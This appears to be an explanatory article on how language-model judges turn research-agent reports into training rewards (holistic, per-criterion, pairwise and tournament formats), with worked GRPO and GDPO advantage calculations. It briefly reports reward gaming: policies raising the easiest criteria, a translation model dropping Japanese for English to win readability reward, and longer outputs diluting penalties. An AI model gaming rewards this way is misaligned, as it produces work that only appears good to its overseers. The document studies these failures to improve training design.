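# Judge reward formats for training research agents: holistic scores, per-criterion scores, pairwise win rates and tournaments

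## Training a research agent with a language model as judge

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading the pages it finds and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under names like "Deep Research". Developers improve them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. In mathematics or programming, software can calculate the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests. A research report has no known solution, so a second language model, the judge, usually reads the reports and assigns the rewards. The judge can score each report on its own or compare reports with each other, and papers from 2025 and 2026 differ on which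 method they recommend.

### Open-ended research tasks

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) define deep research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* as problems that require several rounds of web search, some analysis and a high-quality report. They used a language model to filter 96,147 queries from users of a search-enabled chatbot, and 44,019 fitted the definition. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduce one such query from a training run in *Tournament-GRPO*. The user wants a methodology for a study of how poor sanitation services affect the livelihoods of people in low-cost housing in South Africa.

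By contrast, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question with only one right answer: which material has a band gap of 0.9 eV and a certain dislocation density? The answer is gallium nitride, so a program can grade a reply by matching text. Text matching would not work in the sanitation case, because two sound reports could share hardly a sentence. One might propose a household survey followed by interviews, while another might run both at once, and matching against a stored answer would mark at least one of them wrong. A good report may also include things the question doesn't mention. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment, where a good explanation mentions side effects and costs even if nobody asked.

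One way around the problem is to train on short-answer questions and hope that the skill carries over to reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested several agents trained this way, using four benchmarks of long answers. Search-R1-7B averaged 14.9 points, well below the 36.5 of Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size with a simple search step. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent, averaged 50.0. DR Tulu-8B, which was trained directly on long-form questions, averaged 65.6. These agents start from different base models, and the older ones write no citations, which lowers their scores on one benchmark, so the gaps only roughly measure the shortfall from short-answer training.

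### One training step

Yang and colleagues use a fairly typical set-up. The policy, meaning the model in training, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and the queries come from DR Tulu. The policy attempts each query eight times. Each time, it alternates between written reasoning and two tools, one that returns search results and one that opens a web page, and after at most eight turns it must answer. A complete attempt, including the searches, is called a rollout, and the eight rollouts for the same query form a group.

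Next the judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, assesses the answers. Its scoring prompt contains the query, the grading criteria and the final answer, but not the searches. Other designs show the judge more, such as the reasoning and tool calls in *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A formula turns the judge's verdicts into eight rewards, and a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards into eight advantages. The sign and size of each advantage set the direction and strength of the push that its rollout gives the policy.

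The update makes a rollout's tokens (words and word fragments) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives every token of an answer the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. A good search and a badly written paragraph in the same rollout therefore get the same advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy. Shao and colleagues exclude the text that tools return from the update, since the policy did not write it. Yang and colleagues process 16 queries per step, so each update uses 128 reports, and the next step uses new rollouts from the updated policy.

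### Rubrics and the format reward

A judge with no further instructions has to decide for itself what a good report is. Most research-agent training supplies a rubric, a list of requirements for the answer, often with weights. Each requirement is a criterion. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five to seven criteria for every training query and kept them fixed during training. For the sanitation query it produced seven:

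| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Names the design, population, sampling, data collection, analysis and ethics | critical | 3 |
| Justifies the choice of methods | critical | 3 |
| Keeps to the given title and scope | critical | 3 |
| Defines terms such as "poor sanitation" in measurable ways | important | 2 |
| Draws on relevant literature and South African policy | important | 2 |
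| Discusses validity, reliability and bias | important | 2 |
| Has a clear structure and academic tone | important | 2 |

The weights add up to 17. A report can lose 3/17 of the score, about 18 percent, for leaving out the sampling plan and the other core components, and about 12 percent for bad prose. The numerical weights affect the reward only when a formula combines separate scores for the criteria. Otherwise the judge receives the words "critical" and "important" and weighs the criteria itself.

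Rubrics vary in origin and detail. Sharma and colleagues use 2,593 criteria written by human experts, with 20 to 43 for each of 101 prompts and weights from −5 to 5. The negative weights penalize faults such as false statements. Shao and colleagues let a language model add criteria during training, in response to strengths and weaknesses in the policy's latest reports. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that exact matching amounts to a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known answer".

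The policy also earns a separate reward for layout. Its instructions require reasoning first, then searches, then exactly one final answer, each inside its own markers, and a program can check this without a judge. In Yang and colleagues' tournament runs, a rollout earns a format reward of 1 if it follows the layout and 0 if it doesn't, and the program adds this to a quality reward between 0 and 1. The format reward is large enough that if the best report in a group breaks the layout and the worst one follows it, both get a total of 1. When all eight reports in a group follow the layout, the format reward is the same for each and doesn't affect which report the policy learns from. Shao and colleagues add further rewards for searching and for citations that support their claims.

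### Four ways to ask the judge

Yang and colleagues print excerpts from two of the reports on sanitation. Report A specifies which neighborhoods to sample and which residents qualify for the study. Report B outlines a survey followed by interviews, but it is less well organized, and one of its headings is "Queenship and Reliability".

In holistic scoring, the judge reads report A with the whole rubric and returns one number, perhaps 8 out of 10, then does the same for report B in a separate call. In per-criterion scoring, it grades report A on the seven criteria, with one call per criterion, and does the same for report B. A formula then combines each report's grades.

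The other two formats compare reports directly. For a pairwise win rate, the judge reads every pair of reports, including A and B, and picks the better one in each. A report's reward is the share of the other seven reports that it beat. In a tournament, the eight reports enter a random knockout draw, and the winner of each match earns a point and advances, so A and B may never be compared. The excerpts come from a run with two tournaments per group, in which A earned three points and B none. After the points were rescaled and the format reward was added, A received 2.0 and B received 1.0.

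### From rewards to advantages

GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Take three reports that deserve 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, and the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, here 0.216, which gives advantages of 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The policy moves toward the first two reports and away from the third. The same three reports under less perfect judges:

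| The judge | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| scores correctly | 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
| is too harsh by 0.10 on every report | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
| squeezes the scores together | 0.62, 0.61, 0.57 | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
| squeezes them and marks the first 0.04 too low | 0.58, 0.61, 0.57 | −0.39, +1.37, −0.98 |

GRPO subtracts the mean score, so an error shared by all the reports cancels out, however large it is. But an error of 0.04 in a single report's score can make the policy learn to avoid the best of the three. GRPO therefore depends more on correct score differences within a group than on a correct absolute level. The drawback of subtracting the mean is that GRPO still reinforces the least poor report when all eight are poor.

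Judges tend to score reports within a narrow range. Du and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that models give uniformly high scores to reports they read in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards that cluster in a range such as 0.8 to 0.9 as the policy improves. When they had the judge score one example group repeatedly, its scores for the same answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive the chance that an advantage has the right sign under such noise in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. If the judge's errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the true differences, a report one standard deviation from the mean of a group of eight gets the right sign about 86 percent of the time, and reports closer to the mean get it less often.

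If every report in a group gets the same reward, each reward's distance from the group mean is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that, with pass-or-fail rewards and eight attempts per group, 44 percent of groups would be tied in this way. Finer scores make exact ties rarer, but when a judge gives all eight reports a 9, the agent learns nothing from them, just as when a checker passes them all.

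The division by $\sigma$ is contested. It gave the squeezed scores in the table the same advantages as the well-spread ones, and it magnifies noise along with real differences. A variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean, so the squeezed scores would yield advantages of only 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions on which nearly every attempt failed and a few succeeded count for less, even though they may be worth learning from.

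### Stability, cost and accuracy

One meaning of stability in this literature is repeatability, or whether the same answer gets the same reward again. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tests this by rewarding the same eight rollouts four times for each of 500 prompts and measuring the variance. Exact repeats can make a judge look more stable than it is. Zheng and colleagues changed the wording and order of travel plans but not their content. With random sampling switched off, Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical text, but its scores across these versions of a plan had a standard deviation of up to about 1.3 points.

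The judge's decisions in the sanitation example were inconsistent. A knockout among eight reports has three rounds, so the winner of each tournament earned three points in it. No report totaled more than Report A's three points over both tournaments, so two different reports must have won, and each must have lost its opening match in the other tournament. If the judge had followed one consistent ranking, the top report would have won both times.

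The other meaning is whether the policy keeps improving during training, rather than stalling or getting worse. Repeatable scores on the policy's current answers don't guarantee this. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for writing and roleplay, shows a fixed scorer whose rewards bunch together as the policy improves, until they hardly separate one answer from another.

The simplest way to compare the formats' computing time is to count judge calls. For eight reports and a seven-item rubric, holistic scoring takes 8 calls, scoring each criterion separately takes 56, comparing all pairs takes 28, and a single knockout tournament with two reports per match takes 7. This count only roughly approximates computing time, because a comparison prompt has to include at least two reports and is therefore longer than a prompt for scoring one.

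A reward is accurate if it ranks answers as a trusted grader would. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine translation, measures accuracy as the share of pairs in a group that the judge orders correctly. A tie counts as correct only if the grader also sees a tie. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so a judge that orders 21 of them correctly scores 75 percent. The trusted grader may be a person or another model. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and had three of them score the reports on each task, while *GRRM* took some of its reference rankings from Gemini-2.5-Pro. High accuracy on those rankings means agreement with Gemini, and people may rank the same answers differently.

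The measure also counts every misordered pair equally, but the effect on GRPO training depends on which reports the judge misorders. If the judge swaps the two best reports in the three-report example, both still get positive advantages and the policy still moves away from the worst. Swapping the best and worst reports misorders more pairs, but it also moves the policy in the wrong direction.

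## Scoring each answer alone: one holistic score or one score per criterion

Holistic and per-criterion scoring both grade a report without comparing it to the other seven in its group. In holistic scoring the judge decides how to weigh the criteria, while in per-criterion scoring a fixed formula does. This difference affects which of the judge's errors reach the reward and how much GRPO amplifies them.

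### The prompts and the formulas

Yang and colleagues ran both formats with the same rubrics and the same judge. Their holistic prompt shows the importance label of each criterion and asks for one score from 0 to 10, without an explanation. The judge may use decimals such as 7.5. If report $i$ scores $z_i$, its reward is

$$r_i^{\text{holistic}} = \frac{z_i}{10}.$$

The per-criterion prompt contains a single criterion and tells the judge to leave the others out of account. The judge again answers with a number from 0 to 10, and the program divides it by 10. Writing $z_{i,k}$ for the resulting score of report $i$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the reward is the weighted mean over all $R$ criteria:

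$$r_i^{\text{criteria}} = \frac{w_1 z_{i,1} + w_2 z_{i,2} + \dots + w_R z_{i,R}}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_R}.$$

Critical criteria have a weight of 3 and important ones a weight of 2, as in the sanitation rubric, and optional ones have a weight of 1. The per-criterion prompt includes the importance label, although the judge doesn't need it to grade a single criterion. If the judge grades critical criteria more strictly, importance affects the reward through both the weight and the grade.

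Gunjal and colleagues call the two formats implicit and explicit aggregation. They use a coarser version of the formula, in which the judge answers only yes or no on each criterion. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"). They chose these weights by hand and warn that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

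### How a strong criterion makes up for a weak one

Here are two invented reports on the sanitation query, graded on the seven criteria from the rubric above:

| Criterion | Weight | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core components (design, sampling, ethics and so on) | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Justification of methods | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Keeps to the title and scope | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Defines its terms | 2 | 5 | 7 |
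| Literature and policy | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Validity and bias | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Structure and tone | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Weighted mean, divided by 10** | | **0.69** | **0.69** |

Report C is a complete methodology with thin references. Report D reads better but leaves out much of what a methodology should contain. The formula gives them the same reward because one point on a critical criterion always counts as much as one and a half points on an important one. GRPO then gives them the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that if a program adds up several rewards before normalizing them, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two answers with the same weighted sum. A policy can exploit this by improving whichever criteria are easiest.

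A designer can restrict the trade. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that gives an easy reward only if a harder one reaches a threshold. In the paper's mathematics runs, an answer got credit for being short only if it was also correct. Applied to the sanitation rubric, the rule might count structure and tone only when the core components score at least 5. Report D would then lose 16 of its 118 weighted points and fall to 0.60, while Report C would stay at 0.69.

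A holistic judge can apply such a rule without anyone writing it down, for instance by refusing to go above 5 for a methodology with no sampling plan. But it may also weigh the criteria differently from one call to the next. Zheng and colleagues model this for travel plans that have to satisfy several people. Their model carries over to rubrics if criteria take the place of travelers:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_k (w_k + \eta_k)(u_k + \delta_k) + \varepsilon.$$

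Here $u_k$ is the report's true quality on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the criterion should have (the weights sum to 1), $\delta_k$ is the judge's error in grading it, $\eta_k$ is the drift in its weight, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Weight drift distorts the scores of uneven reports most. Report C scored 9 on core components and 4 on literature, so it loses half a point out of 10 if the judge shifts a tenth of the total weight from core components to literature. A report that scored 7 on every criterion would lose nothing from the same shift.

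A fixed formula sets every $\eta_k$ to zero but leaves the grading errors $\delta_k$. Averaging reduces these errors if they are independent. With the sanitation weights, whose squares sum to 43, and independent errors of the same size on all seven criteria, the error of the weighted mean is $\sqrt{43}/17$, or about 0.39, times the error of a single grade. Averaging does not reduce an error that the judge repeats on every criterion, such as a bias toward long reports.

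A criterion's effective weight also differs from its nominal weight in the formula. Suppose the judge gives an average of 8 to reports that satisfy a critical criterion and 7 to reports that don't, but averages of 9 and 3 on an important criterion. Satisfying the critical criterion then adds 3 × 0.1 / 17, or 0.018, to the reward. Satisfying the important one adds 2 × 0.6 / 17, or 0.071, four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the two averages the criterion's reward gain and shows that the effective weight is the nominal weight times this gain.

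Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling each criterion so that all the gains were equal, but the rankings got worse. This happened even with correct labels for every criterion, which a training run would not have. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the share of groups ranked entirely in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain means dividing by a small number, which also enlarges the judge's random errors on that criterion. The scores in this study come from the judge's probabilities of answering yes and no, but the same arithmetic applies to a 0–10 scale.

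Importance weights didn't clearly help in their tests either. Compared with equal weights, the dataset's official weights improved the share of correctly ordered groups in four combinations of judge and formula, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in two. But this wasn't a fair test of importance weights, because the "right order" was based only on how many criteria each answer satisfied.

### Ties and narrow ranges

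A holistic judge that gives almost every report 7, 7.5, 8 or 8.5 has only four rewards for eight reports, so some must tie. If it grades each of the seven sanitation criteria with the same four numbers, the weighted mean can take 50 different values, and ties become much rarer. Yes-or-no grades on the seven criteria allow 16 values. When Fan and colleagues reduced Mistral-7B's scores to yes or no, the share of groups in the right order dropped from 75.3 to 31.4 percent, partly because a tie between unequal answers counted as a mistake.

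If a holistic judge gives all eight reports in a group the same score, only the other rewards affect the update. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a setup where a judge grades the reasoning behind a plan and a separate check tests whether the plan works. When the judge's scores tie, the ranking depends only on the check. In research training, if the other rewards mostly measure layout, the policy would learn mainly about layout.

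The weighted mean has more distinct values than a single grade, but not necessarily a wider range. If the reports' strengths on different criteria are unrelated, averaging shrinks the true differences by the same factor of 0.39 as the errors, so the mean is no more reliable than a single grade. It is more reliable when some reports are better than others across criteria. Yang and colleagues also worry that easy criteria saturate as training goes on. Once all eight reports get full marks for scope and structure, 5/17 of the score is the same for all of them.

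### What dividing by the standard deviation does to noise

Within one group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges true differences and errors equally, so it does not make the judge less reliable. It does harm when a training step combines groups from several queries.

For example, a judge's errors might have a standard deviation of 0.03 on each of two queries, while the reports' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the first query and 0.01 on the second. Errors would then make up about 2 percent of the variance in the first group's scores and 90 percent in the second's. After the division, both groups would have advantages of the same overall size, so the policy would learn as much from the second group, where the ranking is mostly chance, as from the first. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be about one-sixth the size of the first's.

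*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's update for a query. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation of the scores quadruples it, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers when a preference-based reward gave finely graded but noisy scores. It made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

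Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It drops the division by the standard deviation for a different reason. They trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one of eight attempts is right on one problem and four of eight on another. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the sizes of the advantages would add up to 1.75 for the first problem and 4 for the second, so the first total would be 44 percent of the second. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that to 66 percent. They regard this extra weight for very hard and very easy problems as a bias.

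Dr. GRPO also changes how a rollout's length affects the update. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a bad report of 8,000 tokens is penalized a quarter as much as each token in an equally bad report of 2,000. This lets the policy soften its penalty for a bad answer by writing more. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, and wrong answers became much shorter in its experiments. A run that adopts the whole method therefore differs from a GRPO run in its treatment of both length and spread. The experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, so they did not test the effect on judge noise.

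*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation. It argues that the variance of a question's rewards indicates how sharply the policy's gradient changes on that question, so the division gives each question a suitable step size. On two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was largest in the middle of training. It was smaller early on, when gradients were noisy, and it stopped growing late in training. The argument is harder to apply to judged reports, because low variance in a group of reports may mean only that the judge cannot tell them apart, whereas in mathematics it means that nearly all the attempts succeeded or nearly all failed.

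### Normalizing each criterion separately

GRPO combines the criteria and then normalizes the result. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverses the order. It works in three steps:

1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean score on that criterion and divide by the group's standard deviation on it.
2. Multiply each result by the criterion's weight and add them up for each report.
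3. Normalize these sums across all the reports in the training batch.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, and Liu, Dong and colleagues added weights and the batch step in GDPO. The motivating example for GDPO compares two groups of two attempts, with a reward for each of two pass-or-fail tests. In both groups, one attempt passes neither test. The better attempt passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage in both groups, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much in the second.

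A group of four reports shows how the two methods can disagree about which report to reinforce. The rubric has one critical criterion, core components, with weight 3, and one important criterion, structure, with weight 2. The judge's scores for core components lie close together, and its scores for structure lie far apart:

| Report | Core components | Structure | Weighted mean | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
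|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.59 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.59 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −1.29 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.29 | +1.00 |

For GRPO, the weighted means average 0.69 and have a standard deviation of 0.085. Report 2 beats Report 1 because its lead of 0.40 on structure outweighs its deficit of 0.10 on core components, the critical criterion. For GDPO, the standard deviation is 0.05 on core components and 0.20 on structure, so each report is one standard deviation above or below the mean on each criterion. Report 1 gets 3/5 × 1 − 2/5 × 1 = 0.20, and Report 2 gets −0.20. The batch step rescales these sums but doesn't change their signs, because the sums in every group average zero.

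GDPO therefore restores the intended priority of core components if the gap of 0.10 is real. The method multiplies differences on core components by 20 and differences on structure by 5, so it amplifies a judge error on core components four times as much as one on structure. Fan and colleagues' failed rescaling had the same problem.

GDPO partly protects against noise in rubrics with many criteria. The weighted sums have a standard deviation of 1 if all seven sanitation criteria rank the reports the same way and with the same relative gaps, but only about 0.39 if the scores on each criterion are independent noise. The batch step preserves this ratio, so the advantages are about 2.6 times as large in a group whose criteria agree as in a group whose scores are pure noise. GRPO scales the advantages in both groups to the same size. GDPO's protection fails if the judge makes the same error on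 every criterion, because the errors then look like agreement.

### How the score range interacts with the format reward

Yang and colleagues' holistic runs add a format reward of 0 or 1 to the holistic score. Their per-criterion runs average the format reward with the weighted mean of the criterion scores, which halves the sum of the two. Under GRPO, both rules give quality and format the same relative influence, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so the per-criterion advantages would be half as large as with a plain sum.

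The nominal weights are equal in both rules, but the actual influence of each part depends on how far its values spread within the group. Suppose seven of eight reports follow the layout, with quality scores evenly spaced from 0.70 to 0.80, and the eighth breaks it, with a quality score of 0.75. The totals run from 1.70 to 1.80 for the seven, and the eighth gets 0.75. The mean is 1.625 and the standard deviation 0.332, which gives:

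- best report: (1.80 − 1.625) / 0.332 = +0.53
- worst report that follows the layout: (1.70 − 1.625) / 0.332 = +0.23
- report that breaks the layout: (0.75 − 1.625) / 0.332 = −2.63

The policy moves toward all seven reports that follow the layout, including the worst, and the best gets only 0.30 more than the worst. If the eighth report had also followed the layout, the best would have received +1.60 and the worst −1.60, a difference of 3.2. A single layout failure therefore makes the signal about quality more than ten times weaker.

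Now spread the seven quality scores evenly from 0 to 1, and give the report that breaks the layout 0.5. The mean total is 1.375 and the standard deviation 0.455. The table compares this group with the previous one, and with GDPO's treatment of quality and layout as two separate rewards:

| Method and quality range | Best report | Worst that follows the layout | Breaks the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
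| GRPO, 0.70 to 0.80 | +0.53 | +0.23 | −2.63 |
| GRPO, 0 to 1 | +1.38 | −0.83 | −1.93 |
| GDPO before the batch step, either range | +1.98 | −1.23 | −2.65 |

With the wider range, the policy moves away from the worst report even though its layout is correct. Ichihara and colleagues provide a way to measure this change. When two rewards are uncorrelated, as they are here, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For quality, the correlation is 0.09 in the narrow group and 0.69 in the wide one. Squaring the correlation gives quality's share of the variance, which rises from under 1 percent to 47 percent with the weights unchanged.

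Ichihara and colleagues also show that a policy can exploit one reward when it varies more than another. They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, and a model trained with GRPO learned to raise them by avoiding difficult Japanese words. Eventually it stopped using Japanese characters and answered in English.

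The imbalance can also hurt formatting. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After training with GRPO, the model used the correct format in 76 percent of test answers, compared with 0 percent when GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed. One likely reason is that, without the division, groups with large differences in correctness dominated each batch, while groups whose answers differed only in format had small advantages.

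GDPO gives the same result for both quality ranges because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. Yang and colleagues used it only with per-criterion scores, reasoning that with a single holistic score it differs from GRPO only in how it treats the format reward. The table shows that this difference can matter a great deal when a report breaks the layout. The fix in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) would not restore the balance between quality and layout within the group, because it changes only the number by which GRPO divides their total.

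The size of this effect depends on how often the policy breaks the layout. If 5 percent of rollouts break it, about a third of groups contain at least one failure, compared with about one group in 13 if 1 percent do. The effect is therefore likely to be strongest early in training, before the policy has learned the layout.

It also complicates comparisons between reward formats. Yang and colleagues rescale tournament points so that the best report in each group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but they leave holistic scores as the judge gave them. In groups with a layout failure, an agent trained on tournament points can therefore learn more about quality than one trained on holistic scores, even if the tournament judge ranks the reports no better.

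## Comparing answers: pairwise win rates and tournaments

Two reports can get the same holistic score, but a judge that must name the better one has to separate them. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models judged descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger model gave 731 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0, so half of the pairs it should have ordered were tied. When it ranked the descriptions in groups instead, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were tied.

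A program still has to turn the judge's choices into rewards. With a flawless judge, win rates and tournaments both give the best answer the highest reward, but they differ in how much the policy learns from the other seven.

### The win rate

The judge compares every pair of answers in the group. If answer $i$ wins $w_i$ of its $K-1$ comparisons, its reward is

$$r_i^{\text{pair}} = \frac{w_i}{K-1}.$$

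Suppose eight answers are numbered by true quality, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). With a flawless judge, answer 1 gets seven wins, answer 2 gets six, and so on down to none for answer 8. Dividing each count by seven gives rewards of 1.00, 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using a win rate as the reward. The usual method at the time was to train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the policy on its scores. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy and colleagues left out the reward model and rewarded each attempt by how often it beat the policy's other attempts. They proved that the policy, averaged over training, approaches a mixture of behaviors that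 no alternative beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that mixture chooses A, B and C equally often.

The version for tasks with prompts samples several attempts per prompt and averages each attempt's results against the others, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. This average equals twice the win rate minus 1, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either. The proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the experiments used simulated robots and small choice problems, with no language models. When the experimenters flipped some of the preferences at random, the win rate did noticeably worse than a learned reward model on some tasks, probably because the reward model averages errors over many comparisons.

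### The tournament

The tournament method comes from research on search engines. *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rank 100 documents by relevance, which is too many for one prompt and makes 4,950 pairs to compare. Its format is borrowed from the football World Cup. The model reads small groups of documents and picks the most relevant in each, cutting the field from 100 to 50, 20, 10, 5 and finally 2. A document earns one point each time it advances. Half of the documents therefore end a tournament with zero points, so TourRank adds up the points from ten tournaments to get a finer ranking. On one standard set of search queries, a measure of how well the top ten were ordered rose from 66.2 with one tournament to 69.5 with two and 71.6 with ten.

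Chen is also one of the lead authors of *Tournament-GRPO*, which applies the method to rollouts. Yang and colleagues compute the reward for a query as follows:

1. Start with all $K$ answers and shuffle them.
2. Divide them into matches of $G$ answers each.
3. In each match, show the judge the query, the rubric and the $G$ answers, and have it pick a fixed number of winners.
4. Give each winner one point and drop the losers.
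5. Shuffle the winners and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the field is down to a set number of finalists.
6. Run the whole tournament $M$ times from the start, adding each answer's points to its total $s_i$.
7. Rescale the totals so that the lowest, $s_{\text{low}}$, becomes 0 and the highest, $s_{\text{high}}$, becomes 1:

$$r_i^{\text{tour}} = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}.$$

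The format reward is added to this score, as in the other formats. The method allows later rounds to be worth more than one point, but Yang and colleagues made every round worth one point.

They tested two brackets. The first is a standard knockout, in which two answers meet in each match and the winner advances. Suppose eight answers, numbered from best to worst, are drawn as 1 against 6, 3 against 4, 2 against 5 and 7 against 8. With a flawless judge, answers 1, 3, 2 and 7 advance. Answer 1 then beats 3, answer 2 beats 7, and answer 1 wins the final. The points are always 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but the draw affects which answers get them. Here the seventh-best answer earns a point because it met the worst, and the fourth-best earns nothing because it met the third-best.

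In the second bracket, four answers meet in each match and two advance. Two opening matches reduce the field from eight to four, and the two that advance from a final match are joint winners. The points are always 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the draw puts the four best answers in one opening match, the third-best earns no points and the sixth-best earns one.

### Expected points

Averaging over all possible draws removes this luck. In a knockout of eight answers with a flawless judge, the answer of true rank $k$ can beat only the $8-k$ answers ranked below it.

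- It wins its opening match if its opponent, who is equally likely to be any of the other seven, is one of the inferiors. The chance is $(8-k)/7$.
- It wins its second match if it is the best of the four answers in its half of the bracket. There are 35 possible sets of three companions, and $\binom{8-k}{3}$ of them contain only inferiors.
- It wins the final only if it is the best of all eight.

Since each win is worth one point, the expected total is

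$$E_k = \frac{8-k}{7} + \frac{\binom{8-k}{3}}{35} + [k=1],$$

where the last term is 1 for the best answer and 0 for the others. For the eight answers this gives 3, 1.43, 1.00, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. The first term is exactly the win rate. A knockout therefore pays the win rate in its opening round and adds a bonus in the later rounds, which goes mostly to the top answers. The best answer's bonus is 2 points, the second-best's is 0.57, and answers 6, 7 and 8 get none.

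The results of a single knockout can differ greatly from these averages. The second-best answer meets the best in the opening round in one draw out of seven and finishes with zero points, the same as the worst answer. It reaches the final only if the draw puts it in the opposite half from the best, which happens in four draws out of seven.

With matches of four, by contrast, a flawless judge always advances the two best answers, wherever the draw puts them. Each gets 2 points in every tournament, so repeating the tournament cannot separate them. The third-best answer earns a point unless it shares its opening match with both of them. From best to worst, the expected points are 2, 2, 0.86, 0.63, 0.37, 0.14, 0 and 0.

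### How hard each format pushes the policy

The next table gives the advantages GRPO would compute from these rewards when all eight answers follow the layout. The tournament columns use the expected points, which the totals approach after many repeats. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 does not change the advantages, because GRPO's normalization cancels it.

| True rank | Win rate | Matches of two | Matches of four |
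|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.53 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| 2 | +1.09 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

With win rates, the best answer receives 44 percent of the total positive advantage. With a knockout it receives 76 percent, so the policy learns mostly from one report in eight. The fourth-best answer is above average by win rate but below average in the knockout, so the policy moves toward it with win rates and away from it with a knockout. Win rates also push the policy much harder away from the worst answer, so they discourage a serious fault, such as invented sources, more strongly when the worst reports in a group have it.

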